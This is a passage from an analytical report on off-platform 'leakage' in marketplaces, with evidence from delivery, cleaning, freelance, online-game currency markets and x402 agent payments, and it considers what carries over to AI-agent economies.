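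The 3.92% rate before the commission is surprising, because those drivers had no fee to avoid. Drivers on the free plan could take only two jobs a day, so some may have used private deals to get around the limit. Some of the detected deals may also have been errors. Even a low error rate matters when an operator counts offenders instead of deals. In a sample of 1,971 drivers, two thirds had at least one detected private deal over 137 days. They averaged about 137 jobs each. A rule that wrongly flagged one in 200 honest jobs would flag about half the honest drivers with that many jobs. An operator should therefore measure the share of an owner's trades that look suspicious, since most busy owners will eventually have at least one suspicious trade.

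Location data from a home-cleaning app in Moscow gave the opposite result. Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2022), in *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, used an average of 57 location readings per cleaner per day, including off hours. According to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Wants to Ditch the Middleman. Or Do They?* (2024), a cleaner was within 500 metres of the client's home 88% of the time during a scheduled job. The chance of being that close to a past client's home was under 3% between jobs and about 2% in the months after a cleaner's last scheduled job, when private cleaning should have shown up. Astashkina and colleagues conclude that at most one in 83 relationships formed on the app ends in private dealing.

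Bray suggests that customers kept using the app because they wanted a platform's security when letting a stranger into their homes, and because people who use such an app have already chosen not to hire privately. They seemed to have reason to deal privately, since the app added markups of up to 40% and many Russians pay for services informally. The method would miss a cleaner who deleted the app before going private, so the true rate could be higher than one in 83.

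A survey on a large freelance marketplace, cited in both the delivery study and a study of freelancers by Grace Gu, estimated that about 90% of matched transactions end up off the platform. The difference between 90% and one in 83 probably comes partly from the method and partly from the type of work. An operator therefore can't use human platforms to set a normal leakage rate.

The Moscow result also makes a drop in repeat business a weaker warning sign. At most 1 in 83 relationships there ended in private dealing, so an operator who treated every pair that stopped trading as a leak would nearly always have been wrong.

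### Scoring messages for intent to leave

Forecasts and logos are delivered online, so location data can't show whether the work continued after a job was cancelled. Gu (2024), in *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces*, used chat messages instead. She studied a large American freelance marketplace that charges freelancers 5% to 20% of what they bill and already had software to search messages for signs of private dealing.

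The software has a list of sensitive words, each with a weight learned from past transactions. It adds up the weights in each message, and the highest-scoring message sets the score for the whole job. Suppose "fee" has a weight of 2, "directly" 1 and "PayPal" 4. "Pay me directly by PayPal and we both save the fee" scores 7, and so does the job, even if its other 39 messages score zero. Averaging all 40 messages would give a score below 0.2. Adding them up would overrate long conversations, since a client who mentioned the fee 40 times would score 80.

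Gu tested whether outside communication encourages private dealing by studying the removal of Skype from China's main app stores, which the government imposed without warning between 19 and 22 October 2017. Gmail, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were already blocked, so freelancers in mainland China lost their main remaining way to contact foreign clients outside the platform. Gu paired 862 of them with similar freelancers in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, where Skype still worked. She compared their jobs for American clients before October 2017 with those completed from February to June 2018.

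The published version reports that the block reduced private dealing by around 18%. A preliminary draft by Gu gives more detail, but its figures are inconsistent. Its introduction gives increases of 27.5% in charges per job and 33.3% in hours, but its results section gives 33.6% and 26.5%. The published abstract gives neither pair, so the 18% is safer to cite. The results section also reports differences in logarithms as percentages; converted exactly, the increases are about 40% in charges and 30% in hours.

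All these figures compare mainland freelancers with the comparison group. Converting the draft's averages out of logarithms shows where the differences came from:

| Typical value per job | Mainland, before | Mainland, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message score | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Total charge | $91 | $102 | $89 | $71 |
| Hours (hourly jobs only) | 12.8 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 10.5 |

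Mainland scores barely moved. About nine tenths of the estimated effect on messages comes from a rise among freelancers who still had Skype. Gu's conclusion holds if mainland scores would have risen as much without the block. The two groups had moved together until then, but the draft doesn't explain the rise. The platform refines its scoring over time, and if it had added the names of apps that worked in Hong Kong but not in mainland China, scores would have diverged in the same way even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Charges and hours don't depend on a word list, and they also point to less private dealing on the mainland, so the overall finding is probably right. But they are indirect measures, because both fall whether a client pays for part of a job privately or needs less work.

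The block may also have affected the score directly, though the net effect is unclear. If "Skype" is on the list, mainland freelancers who could no longer use it would mention it less and score lower. Conversations that moved from Skype to the platform's own chat would raise scores, because the software would have more text to scan.

### What a keyword score misses and what it wrongly catches

A keyword score can only detect wording that resembles past cases. Users who know that "PayPal" triggers a warning can write "the usual way", misspell the word, send a picture of an address or switch to another language. Suppose users make 100 private offers a month and the keyword list catches 80. If a quarter of the users still being caught change their wording each month, the count falls to 60, then 45, then 34, and the operator might think its warnings had worked even though the amount of private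 dealing hasn't changed.

Innocent messages can also raise the score. The marketplace's chat tool couldn't make calls to ordinary phones or host group meetings, so a client who wrote "let's Skype on Tuesday about the logo" may only have wanted to discuss the logo. About 27% of the jobs in Gu's main sample had a score above zero, but one weak keyword is enough for that, so the share is not an estimate of leakage.

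Scoring a job by its highest-scoring message makes long conversations look worse. If each innocent message has a 1% chance of a high score, a job with 10 such messages has about a 10% chance of getting one, and a job with 100 has about a 63% chance. Long messages also tend to score higher, because the software adds up the sensitive words in each message. AI agents can exchange hundreds of messages over one purchase and paste whole contracts into them, so an operator would need to compare jobs of similar length.

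The marketplace manually checked the cases the software detected. This shows how many were false alarms, but not how many offers the software missed. To estimate that, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of messages with a score of zero.

Planting known cases would be a more efficient way to find missed offers. Chintagunta, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Platform Leakage and Disintermediation Prevention*, hiring contractors to pose as buyers on a service platform and ask sellers to deal privately. The contractors used a channel that the platform either could or couldn't monitor, and a private deal would save either a larger or a smaller commission. *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-initiated Disintermediation* (2023), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that 51.7% of sellers across the four combinations were willing to deal privately. Over 40% were willing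 even on channels the platform could monitor, and moving to an unmonitored channel raised the share by up to 21.3 percentage points.

An operator could run the same test on its own score. If 100 undercover buyers asked for private deals in monitored chat, 40 sellers agreed, and the score flagged 28 of those sellers, its hit rate would be 70%. If the score flagged only 18 of 40 willing sellers in a second test three months later, sellers had probably changed their wording. Undercover tests would become less reliable if sellers learned to recognise the test buyers, and copies of an agent could share what they learned.

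The experiment also suggests that a monitored channel reveals roughly two thirds of the sellers who would deal privately. This assumes that about 41% of sellers agree when the platform can read the messages and 62% agree when it can't, which fits the reported average. These percentages measure willingness to leave when asked, and far fewer sellers leave. Many may never receive such an offer, and some who agree will change their minds.

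### Fees and trust as causes

The size of the saving had no significant average effect in the undercover experiment, which seems to contradict the delivery study. The results may differ because the delivery commission went from nothing to 15%, while the undercover experiment compared a smaller saving with a larger one. According to *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-initiated Disintermediation*, a high saving also made some sellers more willing to deal privately and others less willing, so the effects cancelled out on average. Newer sellers and those with higher recent sales responded more strongly both to higher savings and to unmonitored channels.

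Buyers and sellers can also respond differently to financial incentives. In the delivery study, drivers responded strongly to the commission, but the effect of customer coupons, worth about ¥6.5 ($1) on average, was too small to distinguish from zero. An operator that wants to reduce private deals should therefore find out which side is proposing them before deciding whom to pay to stay.

Trust can cause leakage without any change in fees. In *Trust and Disintermediation*, Gu and Zhu (2021) report a randomized trial on an online freelance marketplace. According to the trial's registry entry, *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (2018), the marketplace changed a feature for a random group of more than 5,000 people from 13 February to 10 March 2015, while a similar number kept the old version. *Trust and Disintermediation* found that greater trust made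 clients more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But when trust was high enough, private dealing also rose and offset the extra revenue from better hiring.

The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that trust itself causes leakage. But the researchers registered the trial three years after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose total charges as their main outcome in advance.

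The trial also shows why total revenue may not reveal a leak. Suppose the data market introduces better ratings, and owners buy 20 more forecasts through it each month but move 20 existing purchases outside. The operator still sells 100 forecasts and earns $500 in fees. Comparing new pairs with established ones would reveal the change, because sales would rise between new pairs and fall between established ones.

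### Which signal moved first

In the delivery study, cancellations and detected private deals both rose after the operator introduced a commission, which began on a known date in each city. An operator planning to raise its fee therefore knows when to expect a leak and can collect baseline readings for a few weeks beforehand.

Cancellations are an earlier but less accurate sign of private deals than GPS data. When a customer cancels a delivery booked for the next morning, the operator knows at once but can confirm a private deal only after the driver has made the trip. If the operator had intervened at every cancellation, more than 70% of its interventions after the commission would have been mistaken. Waiting for confirmation would be more accurate but too late to stop that delivery, though it could still help the operator limit later ones.

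The Skype study used messages, charges and hours together, but it can't show which moved first. Each job has one score for the whole conversation, and Gu assigns that score and the final charge to the period in which the job ended. An offer in a job's first week and a reduced payment in its sixth would therefore have the same date. The main analysis also leaves out October 2017 to January 2018, when the block was taking effect and any lead would be easiest to see. Adding those months back didn't change the overall findings, but it doesn't show the order of events within them. Because the marketplace's messages and payments have dates, someone could find the order by measuring the days between the first high-scoring message in a job and the last payment through the platform.

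The undercover experiment shows that sellers will agree to private deals in messages a platform can read. It measured their willingness but not the time from agreement to payment, which could be weeks for a long freelance project and minutes for a delivery.

The evidence on prices is weaker. In the delivery study, the platform set the official price and nobody recorded what customers paid privately. Xie and Zhu estimated an even split of the saved commission, but this is an average, so it can't show whether discounts widened before leakage rose.

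Departures are the least reliable signal these studies measured. In Gu's draft, 224 of the 862 mainland freelancers completed a job after the block, compared with 171 of the 862 in the comparison group. This fits the idea that some freelancers who still had an outside channel had taken their clients elsewhere. But 74% of the mainland freelancers also stopped completing jobs on the platform, even without Skype, so most apparent departures had ordinary causes. The difference between the groups was only about 6 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in a migration rate without a comparison group.

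### Which results should carry over to AI agents

The sellers in all these studies were people. The simulated agent markets described earlier have no private channel, so they can't show whether agents respond to fees or monitoring as people do.

The effect of fees should carry over best to agent economies. An owner who saves $5 on a forecast gains as much as a driver who saves $5 on a delivery, and an agent can calculate the saving on every trade and propose a private deal without feeling awkward. The undercover experiment suggests that responses will still vary, because an agent's instructions may forbid private deals or its owner may value the payment protection that sellers lose when they leave. *Platform Disintermediation*, a theoretical paper on freelance marketplaces, also stresses this loss.

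Blocking a single channel should work less well when others remain open. Gu found an effect in a country that had already blocked the main alternatives to Skype. A ban on virtual private networks, which let users get around the blocks, followed in February 2018. An agent that can open any web address has thousands of channels, so blocking one messaging service would achieve little. If the operator runs the agents on its own machines, it could restrict all their outside connections, but the data market's agents would then lose useful sources along with the private channel.

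Gu's results also suggest where to look for leakage first. The draft found a much larger effect on jobs that needed a lot of communication, and the published version found a larger effect on urgent and highly skilled jobs. The equivalent in an agent market would be a custom forecast that takes several rounds of questions, which could easily include an offer of private payment, rather than a standard shipping record, which needs almost no discussion.

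The Moscow cleaning result should carry over less well to agent economies, because hiring an agent doesn't involve letting a stranger into the home, and agents don't find it tiring to arrange a second payment. Convenience and security may still be worth a large fee, however. An operator whose escrow works well may therefore see little leakage, even if its agents could easily deal outside the platform.

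A later version of the delivery study by Xie and Zhu found that letting customers and drivers negotiate their own prices could increase leakage, but only when both sides had cut out the platform before. If 20% of drivers and 20% of customers have done so, only 4% of random pairs have experience on both sides. Experience may spread much faster among AI agents. If an owner gives a working method to every copy of an agent overnight, the share of experienced pairs could jump within a day. In a marketplace where agents negotiate freely, the past leakage rate would then probably be a poor guide to future leakage.

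The GPS rule could work in a digital market if the operator had a substitute for location. The operator could look for cases where two agents negotiated a trade and dropped it, one owner paid the other a similar amount outside the market within hours, and no similar purchase took place inside it. The operator would need to see outside payments and know which owner controls each address.

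## Evidence from online games with a black market in currency

Large online games are the closest human precedent for a closed agent economy. Thousands of players earn a game's currency by fighting, mining or trading, and spend it with one another. The operator issues the currency, and its servers record every transfer. Most operators forbid players to sell it for real money, but some players would rather buy it than spend weeks earning it, and sellers have always been ready to supply them.

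A typical buyer picks a seller on a website, pays by card or PayPal, and collects the currency from the seller's character inside the game. The operator sees the handover but not the payment, as when the data market's operator could see only the sale of an empty file and not the $150 bank transfer behind it. In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) estimate that outside sales for the Korean game Lineage were about $60 million a year, roughly a quarter of the game's own sales in 2014.

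### Official outlets

Some operators gave players a legal way to buy game currency with real money. CCP Games, which runs the space game EVE Online, introduced PLEX in November 2008, and CCP's *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009) presents it as the alternative to illegal sellers. A player buys PLEX from CCP with dollars and sells it inside the game, for the game's currency (ISK), to another player who uses it to pay for a subscription. The first player has in effect bought ISK with dollars. CCP keeps the dollars, and the amount of ISK in the game stays the same.

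Blizzard set the price of the World of Warcraft Token at $20 and its starting value at 30,000 gold for the American launch on 7 April 2015 (Cheong, 2015, *World of Warcraft's WoW Token System Goes Live Tomorrow*). Ion Hazzikostas, the game's lead designer, says in Eurogamer's *World of Warcraft and the battle against black market gold* that the Token was meant to compete with illegal sellers and, he hoped, undercut them.

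Players can put money in through both outlets but can't take it out. A player with spare ISK can turn it into game time but not into dollars. There are therefore no redemption requests to count, and economic models suggest that the pressure to cash out should instead appear in the price gap.

### What moves the price gap

The official price of ISK depends on the dollar price of PLEX and on how much ISK players will pay for it. PC Gamer reported a store price of $650 for 20,000 PLEX, or 3.25 cents each. If one PLEX sells for 6 million ISK in the game, a billion ISK costs about $5.42. At 5 million ISK per PLEX, a billion costs $6.50.

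The longest public record of black-market prices comes from The Nosy Gamer, a blogger who has followed EVE's illegal sellers since 2013. *CCP's War On Illicit RMT* (The Nosy Gamer, 2021) calls the difference between official and black-market prices the "hazard discount", the price cut that persuades buyers to risk a ban. In July 2015 the median buyer saved $42.13 per purchase (The Nosy Gamer, 2015). But about 31% of purchases were so small that they saved only $7 to $20, roughly the price of a month's play, while the buyers risked a week's ban on all their accounts.

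The gaps below come from that blog, from EVE News 24 (2014) and from Shamp's *World of Warcraft's Ingenious Way of Selling In-Game Currency* (2017).

| Date | Currency | Official price | Outside price | Price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 1 billion ISK | $23.26 | $18.18 | −22% |
| April 2017 | 1,000 World of Warcraft gold | $0.33 | $0.15 | −55% |
| 12 October 2021 | 1 billion ISK | $13.06 | $6.44 | −51% |
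| 12 November 2021 | 1 billion ISK | $12.40 | $8.66 | −30% |
| 14 December 2021 | 1 billion ISK | $13.12 | $7.18 | −45% |

The outside price usually follows the official one, because nobody would risk a ban to pay more than CCP charges. A friend of Eurogamer's writer paid about $300 for 300,000 gold a month before the article and could have bought the same amount for about $160 a couple of weeks after the Token's launch. But the gold sellers stayed in business. Blizzard Watch's *Has the WoW Token killed off illegitimate gold sellers?* (2015) reported five months after the launch that they were undercutting the Token on thinner margins. Two years after the launch, as the table shows, they still charged less than half the official price.

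Enforcement also moves the gap. Bans can raise the outside price by destroying sellers' stock, or lower it by scaring the remaining sellers into clearing theirs. In 2018 the outside price of a billion ISK rose from $4.32 just after Fanfest, CCP's convention, to $6.00 on 15 July. CCP had banned 8,771 accounts for real-money trading since February, and The Nosy Gamer (2018) thinks the bans played a large role, though wars between players and Russia's campaign against the messaging service Telegram may also have disrupted supply. The price fell after bans in EVE Echoes, a separate game in the same setting. The operator suspended 96,000 accounts in February 2023, and EVE Echoes' *PLEX Abnormal Price Fluctuations Announcement* (2023) reports that other bot networks then dumped their ISK as they left, which drove its price down.

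An operator can therefore misread the gap in either direction. In December 2021 CCP cited the "skyrocketing" outside price of ISK as evidence that it was beating the bots. By then the price had fallen most of the way back, and The Nosy Gamer asked whether that meant CCP was now losing. He preferred to watch sales, which had dropped sharply when the gap narrowed to −30%. Nearly all of that narrowing came from a rise in the outside price. If the official price had stayed at $13.06, the gap would still have shrunk to −34%.

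The measured gap between official and outside prices also depends on which outside quote an operator follows. Between June and August 2014 the official price of ISK fell 4.2%. Over the same months the lowest outside quote fell 25.7%, which widened the gap sharply, but the median quote from the twelve sellers in an index kept by The Nosy Gamer (2014) rose 3.1%, which narrowed it. The lowest quote also depends on a single seller, and in one week of that August the cheapest seller raised the price from $13.30 to $18.30.

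### Trading patterns in game logs

Most illegal currency comes from organised groups. "Gold farmers" collect it with automated programs or cheap labour and pass it to a few "bankers", who sell it. Researchers have tried to find these groups by the pattern of their transfers, which an operator can see without knowing anything about what buyers pay.

Lee and colleagues had logs of about 6 million trades by more than 200,000 Lineage players between April 2015 and June 2016. Their network analysis covered the one server out of fifty where outside trade seemed most active. For each week, they built a network that linked characters who traded, then used an algorithm to split it into communities whose members traded mostly with each other. They sorted the communities by shape and checked how many members of each shape of community the operator had banned for using bots.

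| Shape of trading community | Share of trading characters | Share banned for using bots |
|---|---|---|
| One giant community of ordinary players | 10% | 10% |
| Large stars, where everyone trades with a few central characters | 37% | 66% |
| Small stars | 33% | 23% |
| Chains | 16% | 11% |
| Characters who trade with one or two friends | 4% | 8% |

The large star identified sellers. Its outer characters produce currency, spend little of it and send it to the centre. These figures suggest that an operator flagging every character in a large star would catch about 69% of the characters it had banned and wrongly flag about 20% of the rest, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28. That ratio is close to that of the best currency-crisis indicator, but this test identifies existing sellers and doesn't predict new ones.

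Lee and colleagues also class small stars and chains as sellers, but these shapes are much less convincing. Including them makes 86% of the characters on the server suppliers. Using all three shapes would flag 96% of the banned characters, but also about 80% of the others. Members of chains were hardly more likely to be banned than ordinary players. Bans are an imperfect measure of selling, because the operator misses some sellers and some banned bot users sell nothing, but a small star could easily be one person with several spare characters.

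The chains are still instructive because traders formed them in response to a rule. Lineage taxes characters that trade through shops more than forty times a week. Traders who reached the limit handed all their goods to another character, which traded until the first could start again. In the data market, owners facing a cap of 10,000 credits a month could pass credits along a chain of accounts in the same way, and the chain would be visible in the ledger.

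Lee and colleagues then counted trades between supposed sellers and supposed buyers, which made up about 5% of all trades. They compared the weekly totals with listings on two websites that carried about 90% of the traffic to Korea's outside markets. The correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.01 for other trades between communities and −0.13 for trades within a community. The counts evidently track the outside market to some extent, but they account for only about a fifth of the weekly variation in listings.

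In *Dark gold*, Keegan, Ahmed and colleagues found that the network of gold farmers in EverQuest II resembled a drug-trafficking ring. According to a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Similarities between gold farming networks and drug dealing networks* (2010), bans seldom eliminate gold farming because the network stayed connected even after the researchers removed many of its members, and because farmers hid their dealings among legitimate trades. In *Surgical strike*, Kwon, Woo and colleagues traced transfers outward from gold farmers in another game, Aion, because methods that looked only at how individuals played caught the farmers but missed the rest of the group.

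When a few large suppliers dominate the black market, one supplier's decision can move the outside price with no change in demand. In Lineage, many small suppliers competed on younger servers, but a few very large groups had taken over the older ones. On 1 September 2017, most EVE sellers on Player Auctions, a site that hosts many of them, simultaneously raised their prices by 50 to 60 cents per billion ISK. The Nosy Gamer (2017) found no sign of action by CCP and could only guess that the cause was higher payment fees or a cartel.

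### Which moved first

The best-dated episode is from June 2017, when CCP moved against "ghost training", a loophole that gave some sellers a cheap supply of skill points, which players can trade. The Nosy Gamer (2017) gives the sequence:

- **15 June:** CCP publicly declared the practice an exploit.
- **20 June:** The outside price of ISK began to fall, and over ten days it dropped 15.7%, from $4.27 to $3.60 per billion.
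- **About 26 June:** CCP started contacting players who had used the loophole.
- **28 June to 1 July:** The largest seller on Player Auctions disappeared from the listings, and CCP began banning accounts in the bigger operations.

The price started falling about eight days before the largest seller left, which is useful notice of a departure and fits the prediction that the gap moves early when the window is closed. But the price fell in response to CCP's own announcement, so the fall didn't reveal a leak that CCP didn't already know about. Some sellers may also have heard from CCP before the 26th.

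Sales volume can't be placed in this sequence because the figures are monthly totals. Sellers on Player Auctions sold nearly 4.8 trillion ISK in June, about a third more than in May, for $120 less in total. The extra sales could have come before the price fell or because of it. An operator who tracked only the dollar value of sales would have missed the sell-off.

In other episodes the price moved last. The Nosy Gamer (2017) estimates that when CCP bans buyers and sellers together, outside prices start to rise about two weeks later. He bases this on buyers' reviews, which are incomplete because many buyers never post one and sellers sometimes offer unhappy customers free ISK to stay quiet.

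The best account data come from the mass ban of 22 June 2009, when CCP banned a little over 6,200 accounts, about 2% of active accounts. According to The Nosy Gamer (2012), the weekly average number of users online then fell by 13.8% in nine days, from 31,707 to 27,333. GM Grimmi reports that trade fell by only about 10%, while processor use per user fell by 30%. The falls in users and in processor use per user together imply that total processor use fell by about 40%. Heavy server use therefore distinguished the sellers much more clearly than their number or their trade did, which is encouraging for unexplained compute as an indicator of leakage. However, these figures all describe what happened after the ban, and CCP published no outside prices alongside them.

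CCP let players trade skill points from 9 February 2016. The Nosy Gamer (2016) found that the official price of ISK rose as players sold PLEX to buy skills, while the outside price, which usually followed it, fell in March. The gap between the two prices went from −44.5% in February to −57.6% in March, and the dollar value of ISK sold on Player Auctions nearly tripled between January and March. Monthly data are too coarse to show whether sales rose before the gap widened. Part of the change may also have come from cheaper sellers moving to the site from private forums.

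CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) describes EVE's internal economy in fine detail and offers the raw data for download. After a ban wave on 12 October 2016, Mein-MMO found that the total ISK in the game had dropped by 24.85 trillion in a day. Massively OP put the value of the affected ISK at between $303,000 and $405,000. The total fell because CCP had frozen the money, so the drop isn't evidence of what led up to the ban.

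The reports are harder to interpret for the summer of 2019. On 12 July CCP removed the chat list that shows who else is nearby in lawless regions, a change that players called the blackout. Imperium News (2019) calculates from the reports that net new ISK fell from 21 trillion in June to just over 3 trillion in July. In the same month, according to The Nosy Gamer (2019), CCP's bans for real-money trading were 20.4% above the average for the first half of the year, the number of sellers on Player Auctions fell, and outside prices rose 10%. Players cashing out before they quit would explain the extra bans, and the higher price could be due to scarcer ISK as easily as to the bans.

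None of these episodes has daily data on price, transfer volume and account numbers for the weeks before the event, so the order in which they changed cannot be established. Blizzard's *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic* reports that the company closed 73,057 World of Warcraft accounts in two weeks and describes large ban waves as a very small part of its enforcement. Because Blizzard bans accounts continually, there is no period without bans to compare a wave with. Lee and colleagues could have used Lineage's logs and the website listings to test whether transfers or listings tend to change first, but they matched totals for the same week. The test would compare each week's transfers with the following week's listings, and each week's listings with the following week's transfers.

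### False alarms in the games' record

Gifts are the most common innocent transfer, and a sale for outside money looks like a gift in the log because the buyer gives nothing in return inside the game. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017), a study of stolen game accounts, found that 81% of trades among general users also involved no payment. If 5% of trades are outside sales, as Lee and colleagues estimate for Lineage, and all of them are one-way, then 1,000 trades would include 50 sales and about 770 innocent one-way transfers. Only 6% of one-way transfers would be sales, barely more than the 5% found by picking trades at random, so the shape of the network is more useful than any single transfer.

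The operator's own sales and events also distort the indicators. Two weeks after CCP Games' *Global PLEX Market Now Live* (2025) announced a single market for the whole game, CCP cut the dollar price of PLEX by 20% for a weekend. The Nosy Gamer (2025) recorded a lower ISK price for PLEX and a higher volume. If an outside seller's price had been half the official price, the discount would have moved the gap from −50% to −37.5% before any change in the ISK price. Seasonal celebrations also raise activity. CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for April credits one with adding to the ISK in players' hands, in a month when the rate at which ISK changed hands also spiked.

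Slow drift in the price would eventually set off any fixed threshold. The ISK price of PLEX rose by an average of 1.0% to 1.9% a month in the three periods from February 2016 to July 2025, according to The Nosy Gamer (2025). That compounds to 13% to 25% a year with no change in how much currency is leaking. The Nosy Gamer's *A Quick Look At EVE Online's Global PLEX Market* (2025) shows that the price fell from about 6 million ISK to 5 million in the four months after the global market opened.

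A drop in black-market sales can also mislead an operator into thinking its enforcement has worked. The Nosy Gamer (2014) found that after a huge battle between players early in 2014, cheap ISK vanished from Player Auctions and sales fell for about three weeks. Automated play doesn't prove that a player is selling currency, either. In GM Grimmi's *Raging on* (2010), CCP acknowledged that players also run bots for reasons unrelated to real-money trading.

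### What does not carry over to AI agents

Game operators look for bots among human players. They suspect characters that work all day, never chat and follow the same route, and the ban rates that support the star pattern are for bot use. Every participant in an agent economy is a machine, so these signs don't separate sellers from honest traders there. The star pattern is also ambiguous, because a firm that collects the earnings of fifty agents in one account produces a large star, and so does a popular contractor who hands out parts of a job. The operator would need to know who owns each agent before it could infer much from a star.

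People buy game currency to spend in the game, so the outside price depends on how much they enjoy playing and how they feel about cheating. Agents' owners, by contrast, would mostly buy credits to redeem them or to pay for work, and would compare the price with the official rate to the cent. The large price gaps in the table, which lasted for years, would probably close much faster among agents unless a cap or a real risk of punishment kept them open.

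Bans are also a weaker punishment in agent economies than in games. A player who loses an account can lose years of progress, and the hazard discount partly compensates for that risk. An owner can restart an agent in minutes, so a ban does little harm unless it applies to the owner's verified identity or balance. Owners would then accept a smaller discount for the risk, so a narrow price gap could mean that they don't fear the operator, even if many of them are leaving.

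## What public records of agent payments and registrations show

Game operators can see in-game currency change hands but not the money paid for it. Public blockchains record the payment side of such a trade, so anyone can read the amount, the time and the two addresses, but not what the parties exchanged or where they met. Most of the public record of agents paying one another comes from the x402 protocol.

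Suppose a seller in the data market offers a forecast privately for $48 and puts it behind a web address that charges through x402. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain-monitoring firm TRM Labs, describes the sequence:

1. **Request.** The buyer's agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. **Price.** The server answers with code 402, a long-unused web status meaning "Payment Required", and states the price and where to pay.
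3. **Signed payment.** The agent signs an authorisation to move 48 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and repeats the request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
4. **Settlement.** A facilitator, a service that relays such payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's transaction fee, known as gas.

The server then delivers the forecast. Nobody approves the individual payment, and the exchange takes about a second.

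x402 is not itself a closed economy. It has no operator who limits how value enters or leaves, no internal credit and no conversion window. The $48 payment is leakage only because the data market forbids its members to settle outside. x402 matters to the data market's operator as a place where escaped value might reappear, and as a tool that makes escape cheaper.

Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in gas fees for 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample, is about a tenth of a cent. By comparison, the data market charges 5 cents on a 50-cent shipping record. Payment costs therefore no longer keep small trades inside the market, although the buyer still has to find and trust a seller.

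Some of that trust can also be bought outside the platform. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by a blockchain data company, found a merchant checkout on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started. The checkout uses the same kind of signed payment and holds the buyer's money in escrow. One payment processor charged 26 merchants 1% to use it in August 2026. At that rate, protection on a $48 forecast would cost 48 cents, compared with the $5 fee inside the data market. About 4 in every 10,000 payments were refunded. So few merchants use the checkout that it is weak evidence about agents, but it shows that escrow, a main reason to stay on a platform in the economic models, is available elsewhere for about a tenth of the fee.

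Leakage could occur even if the x402 ledger showed little activity. Hodge compares four standards for agent payments and finds that x402 is the only one whose full volume is visible on a blockchain. Another of the four, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment company Stripe and its partner Tempo, also allows payments off the blockchain. *Agentic Payments*, Dune's guide to a public dataset, covers only the part of that protocol's payments that settles on a blockchain. A bank transfer between two owners leaves no public record.

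### Payments that never leave the payer's hands

Transactions carry no label marking them as x402, so Ling and colleagues counted a payment on Base if the USDC contract recorded a signed authorisation and one of 129 addresses belonging to 30 known facilitators relayed the payment. They found 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

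To find out whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control, they then traced who had funded each payer and where the recipients sent what they received, and grouped linked addresses into clusters.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: back to the same address, or around a cluster that no money leaves | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
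| Internal: to another address in the payer's own cluster, which some money does leave | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: to an address with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal cluster, one funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. The recipient sent 98% of its $415,765 back to the funder, and the whole operation cost the cluster $6,917.

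The motive is probably publicity. Public indices rank x402 services by their number of payments, some crypto tokens are marketed on throughput, and the facilitator pays the gas, so Ling and colleagues treat the payment count as a case of Goodhart's law. They don't claim that every internal payment is a sham, because a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern while doing real business. Even then, the internal payments would not be trade between independent parties.

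The estimate of independent trade ranges from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all money not proven fictitious. The lower figure includes only the unattributed money that reached a service listed in the main public catalogue of x402 sellers. The range is wide because most unattributed money went to addresses that nobody can identify.

A leaked payment would probably fall in that gap, because the seller who takes $48 for a forecast behind the operator's back has no reason to advertise in a catalogue. Her sale would be mixed in with about $12.6 million of other payments to unnamed recipients. Some of those recipients are private services, and others may just be wallets.

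The timing of payments helps somewhat in telling real demand from manufactured demand. Ling and colleagues scored each busy payer by how much its activity rose and fell over the day, with 0 for a payer equally active at every hour. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for payers in internal clusters and 0.08 for fictitious payers. The score separated advertised services' customers from fictitious payers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. It works because much real demand still follows people's daily schedules. A forecasting agent that buys records day and night for its owner would score like a fictitious payer.

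Ling and colleagues also trained models on hand-labelled examples, and these models flagged 88% of payers in the unattributed group as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weaker evidence than the payment trails, because honest agents also pay automatically, frequently and in tiny round sums, so the people who labelled the examples may have mistaken some honest agents for manufactured payers.

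### Why the totals differ

Published totals for x402 range from thousands of dollars to billions. Most of the spread comes from the counting rule, which is easiest to see when the chain and period stay fixed. These are all values for Base over the same 280 days, from Ling and colleagues:

| What the count includes | Value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by any address that ever relayed a signed payment | $42.3 billion |
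| Every signed USDC payment | $772.1 million |
| Signed payments relayed by a known facilitator, which they define as x402 | $44.1 million |
| The part that reached an advertised service | $13.3 million |
| The part that reached an advertised service from a payer with no known link to it | $0.19 million |

Bitquery counted every signed USDC payment on five blockchains in August 2026, regardless of who relayed it, and the total was $2.59 billion. About 88% of that passed through one Arbitrum contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. The median payment through the contract was $749, and Bitquery says the contract has nothing to do with agents. Without it, the month's total was $317 million, which still includes $87 million at a trading venue on the Polygon blockchain.

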